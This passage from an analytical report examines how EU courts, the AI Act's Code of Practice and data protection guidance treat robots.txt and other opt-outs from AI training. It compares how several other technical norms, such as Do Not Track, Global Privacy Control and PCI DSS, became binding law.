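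In the Danish case, BoligPortal, a website for rental housing, suspected that the property-data company ReData was copying its listings. To test this, it posted 12 advertisements with invented details, which soon appeared on ReData's platform. ReData admitted collecting eight kinds of data, including rents, locations and numbers of rooms. BoligPortal sued under the EU's database right, which is also subject to the text and data mining exception.

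BoligPortal's data and privacy policy, linked at the bottom of its front page, prohibited crawling, scraping and data mining. ReData objected that BoligPortal should have used robots.txt. According to BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*, BoligPortal replied that it kept the file open so that search engines could index the site, and that it could not have blocked ReData's bot without knowing the bot's name.

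That reply is only partly convincing. BoligPortal could have disallowed all crawlers under "User-agent: *" and then allowed the search engines it wanted by name. This would have covered ReData's unknown bot, but it would also have turned away useful crawlers that BoligPortal had not listed.

The Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court accepted the policy as a valid reservation on 22 October 2025 and granted a preliminary injunction. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)* explains that the policy was part of the site's HTML code, so both people and automated systems could read it. On that reasoning, nearly all text on a web page is machine-readable, so the requirement excludes very little.

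The Danish Eastern High Court overturned the ruling on 12 May 2026 and lifted the injunction. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court required that the automated processes "typically used in scraping" recognise the opt-out and therefore refrain from using the content. A further appeal is listed as pending.

The two appeals courts use similar language, but their tests could produce different results. The Hamburg judges considered what technology could do at the time of copying, so the same plain-language reservation might fail against copying in 2021 and succeed against copying in 2026. The Danish test, at least as Hogan Lovells summarise it, depends on what scrapers typically do. Scraper operators could then keep plain-language reservations invalid by not building software that reads them. Taken literally, the test could even cast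 doubt on robots.txt, since many bots in the Duke University experiment never requested the file. A sensible court would ask whether ordinary scrapers can act on a signal, regardless of whether their operators choose to.

### The dispute over plain language

Many rightsholders have written their reservations in plain language. IFPI, the recording industry's international body, publishes a page called *Reservations of Rights* that links to declarations by music companies reserving their rights, including under Article 4. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in Denmark the music rights organisation Koda and the publishers' association recommended that their members opt out, and that the public broadcaster DR has opted out. A rightsholder who opts out can still sell a licence for mining.

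The best legal argument for accepting opt-outs written in plain language is that recital 18 expressly mentions terms and conditions. Plain language also suits people who don't run a website. A photographer can publish a declaration or negotiate a clause with an agency, but usually cannot edit the agency's robots.txt file. Terms can also make distinctions that robots.txt cannot, such as allowing a search index but not model training.

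Developers object that a crawler visiting millions of sites cannot reliably interpret each one's legal terms. LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of error. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by a technology industry group, argues that crawlers cannot turn legal prose into instructions at the scale of the web, even when the prose is in a structured file, as the TDM Reservation Protocol permits. It considers robots.txt the only opt-out method mature enough to use.

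The argument from scale has weakened as language models have improved. A developer could have a model read each site's terms once and store the answer, rather than rereading them for every page. Errors are a more serious problem. A clause may forbid "commercial use" without saying whether that includes training, or it may conflict with a robots.txt file that allows crawling. In such cases, even a reader with perfect English could not tell what the site's owner wanted.

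In an analysis for Open Future, a European think tank, Paul Keller takes a position between the two camps. Keller, who also edits the IETF's draft vocabulary for AI preferences, agrees with the Hamburg appeal court that the machine-readability requirement makes sense only if software can act on an opt-out automatically. But he thinks the ruling has little bearing on plain-language opt-outs after 2021, and he doubts that the court would decide the same way on similar facts from 2025.

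Keller considers the lack of shared definitions a deeper problem. The stock agency's clause did not mention mining, so software would have had to work out that the ban on bots covered mining. Signals in robots.txt, metadata and terms of use all need agreed meanings for words such as "training" and "search", and courts cannot supply them by ruling on one clause at a time. Keller fears that without shared standards, companies will build a paid layer of access to the open web on top of their own opt-out signals.

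Keller's account of the requirement's purpose is more convincing. A reservation that only a lawyer would notice doesn't help a program decide what to skip. But if software can now find and understand a clear ban on mining, there is no longer a reason to disregard it just because the owner wrote it in English.

### One photograph under each court's reading

Suppose that in 2026 a commercial AI developer uses its own crawler to copy a photograph from a stock photo agency's website for training, and that Article 4 covers training. The agency's terms might forbid all automated downloading, its robots.txt file might contain "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /", or it might use both. The table shows whether the agency has probably reserved its rights in each case.

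| Court | Terms of service only | Robots.txt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court (2024) | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Amsterdam District Court (2024) | Only if automated systems can detect and process the clause | Probably | Probably, because of robots.txt |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court (2025, overturned) | Yes, if the terms are on an HTML page | Probably | Yes |
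| Hamburg Higher Regional Court (2025) | Unclear in 2026, but no for a copy made in 2021 | Probably | Probably, because of robots.txt |
| Danish Eastern High Court (2026) | No | Probably | Probably, because of robots.txt |

The answers for robots.txt are inferences, because none of these rulings depended on a file that barred the crawler in question. They are fairly safe inferences, since a crawler can act on "Disallow: /" without understanding English, which is what the appeals courts wanted. A developer could still argue that the line forbids fetching pages but does not "expressly" reserve mining. However, the Hamburg Regional Court accepted a general ban on bots as explicit enough, and a ban on all crawlers means much the same thing.

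Small changes to the example would alter the result. If the agency's file named only GPTBot, a different developer could say that the agency had not refused its crawler. If the copier were a research organisation covered by Article 3, it could copy the photograph in every case in the table. And if another website lawfully displayed the same photograph without any reservation, the developer might copy it from there, because robots.txt applies only to addresses on one site.

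An agency is therefore safer using both robots.txt and its terms. The file gives crawlers an instruction they can follow, and the terms can explain which uses the agency refuses. Robots.txt has a legal value in Europe that it has never had in the United States.

A rightsholder with a valid reservation still has to find out who ignored it. BoligPortal could plant false listings and watch for them on a competitor's website. A publisher usually cannot see what a language model was trained on, and Like Company's claim about training ran into that difficulty. Article 4 also does not require developers to look for reservations before they copy, though they can be sued if they miss one. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for finding and respecting reservations.

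## How do the AI Act and EU data protection law make AI developers read the opt-out?

The AI Act does not mention robots.txt, but its Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. (A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.) The policy must "identify and comply with" rights reservations under the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

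The AI Act's link to robots.txt is a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Data protection law may also give developers a reason to check robots.txt. In July 2026, Europe's privacy regulators proposed to consider the file when they judge whether a developer may scrape personal data.

A developer with no policy for finding opt-outs breaches the AI Act from the start, even if no rightsholder ever sues. But since the duty is to have a policy, an operator whose crawler misses one file because of a fault might not breach the Act, even if the copying infringes copyright.

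### From the AI Act to RFC 9309

In Measure 1.3 of the Code's copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, as RFC 9309 specifies. RFC 9309 itself contains only a request that crawlers honour those rules. *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank Open Future's response to a European Commission survey, reproduces the commitment in full.

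The promise to read robots.txt is useful in itself because signatories cannot skip the file to avoid learning an owner's wishes. US law gives crawler operators some reason to skip it.

Measure 1.3 also avoids some of the argument over what counts as a valid opt-out. Suppose example.org bars GPTBot from its whole site. OpenAI has signed the Code, so using GPTBot to copy the pages for training would break its commitment whether or not a court would read "Disallow: /" as an express reservation of mining rights.

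The commitment covers crawlers that collect data for mining and model training, so it apparently doesn't apply to a tool that fetches a page to answer one user's question. It also doesn't cover pages that someone else crawled independently, such as those in Common Crawl's collection. Copyright law still applies to those copies, and rightsholders may still opt out in any other way the Directive allows.

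Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they treat robots.txt, and let rightsholders subscribe to updates. This should help site owners who want to block crawlers by name but don't know the names.

The Code refers to future versions of robots.txt as well as the current one, provided that the IETF shows they are workable for AI developers and content owners. If IETF volunteers add a "train-ai=n" preference to the protocol, they could extend what most of the large AI developers have promised to do in Europe, without any legislature voting on it. Brewster Kahle's fear that new AI terms in robots.txt would become law therefore looks reasonable, although the EU did not wait for those terms.

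### What signing the Code changes

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). It appeared on 10 July 2025, a few weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have set common rules itself, according to a presentation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Companies that disliked the Code therefore faced the possibility of compulsory rules instead.

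The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Their confirmation gives the Code more legal weight than an ordinary industry code, but less than a harmonised standard, because the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for such standards.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that don't sign must report what they do instead and explain why it satisfies the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines too.

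A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but its duties under the Act remain. In principle, a developer outside the Code could comply with the Act without following robots.txt. It would need another reliable way to find rights reservations across millions of websites, and no other machine-readable signal is nearly as common. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that reject it.

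The Commission announced 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it respects copyright. Meta refused to sign and complained that the rules stifled innovation (Kroet and Hess, 2025, *Meta won't sign EU's AI code but who will*).

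OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training crawlers fully obeyed the strictest robots.txt file in the Duke University experiment, are on the list. ByteDance and Apple, whose crawlers almost entirely ignored that file, are not. The Code may therefore have mostly recorded good behaviour rather than changed it. The Act is more likely to change conduct, because it applies to every provider of general-purpose models on the EU market.

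### Inspections and fines

The duty to have a copyright policy took effect on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce it until the Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers a year later. For models already on the market when the duty began, the Office cannot enforce it until August 2027, according to the Commission announcement reproduced in Portugal Global's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

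Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The EU amended the AI Act just before these powers began. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones many duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and enlarges the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not change the date for the copyright duty. On 31 July the Commission listed copyright policies among the rules that the AI Office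 would enforce from 2 August (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

Outsiders can prompt an investigation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels: a complaint tool for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The tool for companies expressly covers copyright policies, but a publisher would probably use the public one.

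A publisher first needs evidence that a developer copied its pages. The Act helps by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the official template for this summary, which includes the names of the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the domains scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper whose domain is listed can compare the collection period with the date it added "Disallow: /" to its robots.txt file. A photographer's personal site is unlikely to be listed. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about particular domains but does not require them to.

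### The search for other opt-out protocols

Besides robots.txt, signatories promise to respect machine-readable opt-out protocols that a European or international standards organisation has adopted. They also promise to respect protocols that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions that the EU organises.

To start those discussions, the Commission ran a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It intended to publish a list of agreed protocols after two workshops and to review the list at least every two years. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* notes that the Commission would also expect providers that have not signed the Code to respect the list.

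The survey asked about seven protocols from a study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. Open Future had experience of five.

| Protocol | Where the opt-out sits | Open Future's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol | On the website | Refers explicitly to the Copyright Directive's opt-out, but offers few choices and has limited use, mainly among news publishers |
| C2PA TDM assertions | In metadata inside a media file | Mature and detailed, but easy to strip out and poorly suited to changing web pages |
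| ai.txt | In a text file on the website | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | In a central list | Apparently no longer maintained |
| TDM.ai | In a registry, under a code computed from the work itself | A strong design, but not yet in active use |

The other two were JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange. Two of the seven candidates seemed to be defunct before the consultation closed, which is a good reason to review any list regularly. It also shows a risk of writing a young technical norm into law, since the legal reference can outlast the software.

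The consultation did not produce agreement. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by a trade association for picture agencies, reports "strong disagreement". The Disruptive Competition Project also reported strong disagreement after the first workshop, on 2 June 2026, and added that the Commission then delayed the second. That summer, the Commission replied to Parliament that the process was still under way. On 19 October, Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, still complained of "No agreed standard" in its submission *Key Issues* (2026). Signatories are therefore firmly committed to following robots.txt, but their commitment to follow whatever else the EU agrees on requires little of them so far.

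Technology companies want the IETF to improve robots.txt instead. The Disruptive Competition Project argues that a separate European list would fragment the web and raise costs, and that the Commission has no mandate to impose technical standards. It also objects that publishers control the TDM Reservation Protocol. A site could use the protocol to reserve its rights against all text and data mining while its robots.txt file allows GPTBot, which would leave it unclear which instruction applies.

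Its criticism of metadata inside files is stronger. Anyone can alter the metadata, and many platforms strip it when they compress an image. C2PA was designed to record where a file came from, so a camera's signature in the metadata does not establish who owns the copyright. Adding owners' identities could also endanger journalists and dissidents.

Rightsholders reply that robots.txt protects only a web address, so it does not protect a news photograph that a blog has copied. CEPIC wants the Commission to recognise, alongside robots.txt and the other leading candidates, IPTC metadata, which has carried rights information inside news photographs for more than 20 years. The standards body IPTC has told the AI Office that robots.txt, C2PA and the TDM Reservation Protocol do not cover every use.

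Some supporters of opt-out protocols overstate what the Code already requires. Slides for a W3C (2025) meeting cite the Code as a reason AI providers cannot ignore the TDM Reservation Protocol. But on a plain reading of Measure 1.3, signatories have not promised to follow that protocol, because no formal standards organisation has adopted it and the EU's discussions have not yet endorsed it.

The industry is right that crawlers need consistent instructions, but when signals conflict, crawlers could follow the more restrictive one, as in the IETF's draft vocabulary. Waiting for the IETF to finish its delayed work suits AI developers better than rightsholders, because until then signatories only have to obey robots.txt, which cannot distinguish training from other uses of a page.

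A registry might help with works that move around. The Commission paid for a feasibility study, which Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* summarises. The registry would store a digital fingerprint of each work whose owner had opted out. A developer could compute fingerprints for the files it had collected and remove any files that matched. Because the fingerprint is computed from the image or text itself, a work would still match if its file was renamed, converted to another format or stripped of metadata.

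The study concludes that such a registry could be useful alongside existing protocols. But the registry would not decide who owns a work, so someone could register an opt-out for someone else's photograph. Owners would also have to do the registering. British creators objected to that burden when the UK government considered a similar registry in 2024, and the government has since shelved its plan.

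The opt-out is also under review. In September 2026 the Commission opened a further consultation on copyright and AI, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Technology companies mostly want to keep the present law. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* counts 33 industry submissions to the Commission's copyright review, and 19 of them ask to leave Article 4 as it is, while 9 ask for clarification.

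### Robots.txt in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whose information a page contains, whoever owns the copyright. A developer that scrapes a forum will usually collect names, photographs or contact details, and it needs a legal basis for doing so. Developers can rarely ask everyone for consent, so most private developers rely on "legitimate interest". This basis applies only if the developer's interest is lawful, the developer needs the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

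The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on this in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) make robots.txt part of the assessment in two ways.

The first concerns data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs. Before collecting data, developers should exclude websites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" through measures such as robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. This would help site owners a great deal, but the reasoning is a little strained, because the objection expressed by a "Disallow" line has no obvious bearing on whether the developer needs the data.

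Robots.txt fits better into the balancing of interests, where regulators ask what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data. If users know that a platform uses robots.txt or similar measures against scraping, the Board considers it "less likely" that they can expect a scraper to process their data. In one of its examples, users cannot reasonably expect scraping for AI training because their platform uses both robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and tells them that it does not allow AI developers to use their data. Few people look at a robots.txt file, so the platform's statement to its users probably matters more than the file.

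An owner's silence allows commercial mining under EU copyright law, but the Board writes that the absence of robots.txt "does not amount to consent" under the GDPR. The missing file can still help the developer indirectly. In another example, a public platform has no rule against scraping and warns its users that scraping may happen, and the Board thinks those users can reasonably expect AI developers to collect their data.

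The European Data Protection Board treats robots.txt and CAPTCHAs as the same kind of measure. That comparison failed in Ziff Davis's American case against OpenAI, which depended on whether robots.txt controlled access. A European regulator would ask what the site's users expected, and a request not to crawl the site can affect those expectations even if it doesn't stop any crawlers.

Unlike Measure 1.3, the guidance covers developers that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped, and makes them responsible for their own use of the data. It also gives some weight to the copyright opt-out. The developer in the Board's example, which would generally pass the balancing test, uses only public sources, leaves out works whose owners have objected to data mining, and adds several other safeguards.

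Regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, more than the AI Act's maximum for model providers. But the guidance does not make ignoring robots.txt a violation in itself, and a developer could try to justify its scraping on other grounds. The guidance is also a consultation draft, and the Board accepted comments on it until 30 October 2026, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*. The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that, as of August, the EU's legislators were still negotiating amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025.

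## How long did other technical norms take to become binding, and which ones failed?

Robots.txt was 25 years old when an EU directive gave machine-readable opt-outs legal force. Some other technical norms became binding much faster. In the 1970s, safety rules for genetic engineering became a condition of US research funding 16 months after scientists agreed on them. Minnesota wrote part of the payment card industry's security standard into law less than two and a half years after the standard's release. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws took about as long as robots.txt to become binding. The Do Not Track signal, which works much like robots.txt, never became binding, but a successor did.

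### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT) was a browser setting that let people tell websites they did not want companies to track them across the web. When it was on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent. Recipients could ignore this line, just as crawlers can ignore a "Disallow" line in robots.txt.

*Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) traces Do Not Track to 2007, when privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, for a list modelled on the national Do Not Call list. Two privacy advocates then built a Do Not Track signal into a Firefox add-on. In 2010 the FTC recommended a Do Not Track browser setting, and Microsoft added one to Internet Explorer. The web consortium W3C set up a working group to write a standard.

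In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal unless users turned it off. Advertisers objected that the signal would then reflect Microsoft's choice rather than the user's. Their trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, had agreed with the US government to honour the signal only if browsers did not send it by default, and it told companies they could ignore Microsoft's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a patch for the Apache web server that disabled the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10, but the patch was removed after a few weeks.

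In 2013, California required commercial websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but did not require them to respect it. Most stated that they did not. The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) told the consortium's members.

The Do Not Track standard never settled what a website had to do. The final version, Fielding and Singer's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts and then keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. But it sets no requirements for complying with the user's preference, and leaves those to separate "compliance regimes" that a website could claim to follow. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, criticize the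 standard for leaving companies and regulators to define "tracking", which is not quite right about the final version.

Zimmeck and colleagues know of only one case in which a court enforced the signal, a German decision against LinkedIn.

### Global Privacy Control

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gave Californians the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. The legislature passed it quickly to head off a ballot initiative on the same subject. The act required a "Do Not Sell" link on websites, but these links only let people opt out one site at a time.

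California's Attorney General added a rule that businesses must treat a "global privacy control", such as a browser setting, as a valid opt-out. The rule took effect on 14 August 2020, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Requests to Opt-Out* (2020).

The California Attorney General's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives Do Not Track's failure as part of the justification for requiring businesses to honor a new signal. His office had reviewed numerous privacy policies under the 2013 disclosure law and found that most businesses said they did not comply with Do Not Track. It concluded that they would "very likely similarly ignore or reject" a new signal if they had a choice.

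At that point there was no agreed signal for businesses to obey. A group of researchers, publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in October 2020, about two months after the rule took effect. In the launch announcement, the group acknowledged that there was "no defined or accepted technical standard" and said it would work with the Attorney General to make the signal legally binding. GPC is technically very similar to Do Not Track, since a browser sends a short line with each request. But its message is a narrower instruction not to sell or share the user's data, and California law defines both acts.

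The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora sold shoppers' data by letting outside companies track them in exchange for services such as better-targeted advertising. Sephora allegedly did not disclose the sales, process opt-outs sent through global privacy controls, or fix the violations within the 30 days the law then allowed. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

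Later settlements over GPC involved Healthline, Tractor Supply, PlayOn Sports and Disney. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) reports that at least a dozen states require businesses to honour such signals. From January 2027, browser makers will have to offer Californians an opt-out signal.

Compliance is still poor by some measures. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) describes an audit by webXray, a firm headed by a former Google privacy engineer. The firm visited more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian internet address with GPC switched on. Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google called the audit a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational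 purposes. The figures may overstate the violations, because a cookie doesn't prove that a company sold or shared anything. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

California's regulations still do not name GPC as a valid signal. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), proposed adding it, with comments open until 20 January 2027. The state had already been enforcing the duty for more than four years.

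### Payment card security

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how businesses must protect card data. The major card companies issued the first version in December 2004 and could make shops follow it through contracts, without legislation. A shop that wants to take cards signs a contract with a bank, and the card networks can penalise that bank when the shop breaks the rules.

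If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards have to replace them and refund the fraudulent charges. The banks may struggle to recover the money because they usually have no contract with the shop. This became a political issue in January 2007, when the retailer TJX disclosed a huge theft of card data. Lawmakers in six states introduced bills, but by May only Minnesota had enacted one, according to Proskauer's *In Response to TJX Data Breach, One State Enacts Legislation* (2007). Minnesota's governor signed the bill on 21 May.

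Minnesota's law copied only a small part of the standard. It forbade businesses to keep a card's security code, its PIN verification code or the full contents of its magnetic stripe for more than 48 hours after a transaction was authorized (Salow, Halpert and Lieber, 2007). A year after that ban took effect, businesses also became strictly liable for banks' costs after a breach, so a bank did not have to prove carelessness. These costs included refunding fraudulent payments and notifying cardholders, but excluded any amount the bank had already recovered from a card company (Minnesota Legislature, 2007).

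Proskauer's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* reports that California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, vetoed a similar bill that autumn. He argued that the industry could already impose its standard by contract and was better placed to keep it up to date. Effective private enforcement can therefore be a reason not to legislate.

In 2009, Nevada went further than Minnesota and required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the whole standard. The card industry can so change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new version, much as the IETF could change what signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised.

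Minnesota's liability rule had its first prominent test after hackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013. Banks sued Target for negligence and for violating the Minnesota act, and argued that violating the act was itself negligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2014). The judge let the claim under the act proceed, ten years after the first version of PCI DSS, and Target later settled with the banks.

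### Disclosure of software flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. The practice has no single founding document, but 2000 is a reasonable starting date because that year CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving a report.

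Until recently, companies disclosed security flaws mostly through voluntary cooperation, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, after a series of major attacks, including WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through a flaw in Windows in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

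When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. These duties are so new that a penalty would be surprising.

The reporting duty differs from the earlier norm of coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw among very few people until there is a fix. Under the 24-hour deadline, government bodies learn of the flaw sooner. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected that this would give governments a store of unfixed flaws that spies could misuse or criminals could steal. The act comes closer to the original norm in December 2027, when it will also require manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure.

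### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of these experiments. No accident had occurred, but the scientists worried, for example, that common gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

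About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on non-binding recommendations for recombinant DNA research. They recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments with higher estimated risk, and that some experiments wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on them in June 1976. The guidelines assigned experiments to four levels of laboratory containment according to their risk and prohibited a few.

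NIH enforces the guidelines as a condition of its grants. An institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research has to apply them to all such research there, including projects NIH doesn't fund, and it can lose funding for violations. In an early case, NIH penalised Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1981 for putting genetically modified cells into two patients abroad without the approvals he needed, and he lost research grants.

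The guidelines did not apply to companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills to cover them in 1977 but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance requiring all laboratories there to follow the guidelines. NIH could relax the rules without going through a legislature, and it began to do so in the late 1970s, once experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

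### The intervals

The table shows the time from each norm's start to the first legal text that adopted some of it, and then to the first notable enforcement.

| Norm | Start | What moved lawmakers or officials | Legal text | Enforcement | Years from start to text, then to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | 1994 | Copyright reform, then generative AI | EU Copyright Directive, 2019; AI Act, 2024 | Commission's powers over copyright policies begin, 2026 | 25 (30 to the AI Act), then 32 |
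| Do Not Track | 2009 | FTC's support for a browser setting | California disclosure law, 2013, with no duty to comply | None of the signal itself in the US | 4 to the disclosure law; never binding |
| Global Privacy Control | October 2020 | Ballot initiative, then the failure of Do Not Track | California regulation, August 2020 | Sephora settlement, 2022 | Text came first; 2 to enforcement |
| PCI DSS | 2004 | TJX breach | Minnesota statute, 2007 | Banks' claim against Target, 2014 | 2.4, then 10 |
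| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | About 2000 | WannaCry and other attacks | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | Reporting duties begin, 2026 | 24, then 26 |
| Asilomar recommendations | 1975 | Scientists' own warnings | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Cline penalty, 1981 | 1.3, then 6 |

These durations depend heavily on what counts as the start and the end. If GPC is a second attempt at Do Not Track, the same basic idea took 11 years to become binding and 13 to produce a penalty. A court first gave weight to robots.txt in 2000, six years after Koster proposed it, but as evidence in a trespass case. Card networks could penalise breaches of PCI DSS by contract from the start, long before any bank used the Minnesota act against Target.

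### What separated success from failure

Precision seems to have helped most of the norms that became law. Minnesota chose a part of PCI DSS that leaves little room for dispute because it specifies three kinds of data and a time limit. NIH tied each class of experiment to a level of containment. Do Not Track defined its signal precisely but not how companies should respond to it, so even a willing company could not be sure when it had done enough.

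Whether wide adoption helps a norm become binding depends on who adopts it. Most major browsers offered Do Not Track, which required little of their makers, but the advertising companies that would have lost data mostly ignored it. Robots.txt was in a much better position because the operators of the main crawlers, who had to comply with it, accepted it within months. Yet GPC became binding before anybody had adopted it, so adoption cannot be essential.

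Outsiders can check compliance with Do Not Track and GPC in the same way, by loading a page and watching which cookies appear, so ease of checking can't explain why GPC became binding and Do Not Track did not. Legislatures can also make a norm binding when compliance is hard to check. Nobody outside a shop can see which card data it keeps, and an authority may never learn that a manufacturer knew about a flaw and stayed silent. Ease of checking matters more once the law is in place and a regulator has to find violations.

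In several cases, a regulator or funder was already in place. NIH could withhold grants, and California's Attorney General was already reading privacy policies. The FTC supported Do Not Track but had no rule requiring companies to honour the signal. It could mainly have pursued companies that promised to honour it and then didn't.

An incident can speed up the move from norm to law, as the TJX breach did in Minnesota. But bills prompted by the same breach in five other states had not passed when Minnesota acted, and the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act five years after WannaCry. Asilomar, the fastest case in the table, did not follow an accident.

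Do Not Track had official backing, wide support in browsers and behaviour that outsiders could check. Of the five conditions, it clearly lacked a precise duty and a triggering incident. Global Privacy Control (GPC) had no such incident either, and far fewer users at first. The main difference was that Californians had acquired a legal right to stop the sale of their data, and GPC was a way to exercise it. The statute and regulations also made the duty precise by defining what a business had to stop doing.

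The explanation that a norm became law where a law supported it is not circular, because the legal right existed independently of the norm. California created the right to opt out before GPC existed, and people could already exercise it through a link. GPC then became another way to exercise it. Robots.txt followed a similar path in Europe, where it became a way to exercise the opt-out in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.

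Zimmeck draws a related lesson, that self-regulation does not work for opt-out signals. He co-founded GPC and so has a stake in that view, but the Attorney General's office reached a similar conclusion from the companies' own privacy policies. The claim would be too strong as a general rule about self-regulation, since card networks made PCI DSS effective through private contracts and most large crawlers obeyed robots.txt for years because it suited them. Honouring Do Not Track, by contrast, cost advertisers money and brought them almost nothing in return.

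### The norms nobody remembers

This evidence has a selection problem because people write about norms that became law and mostly forget the ones that faded. The intervals in the table can therefore suggest how long the successful norms took to become law, but not how likely a given norm is to do so.

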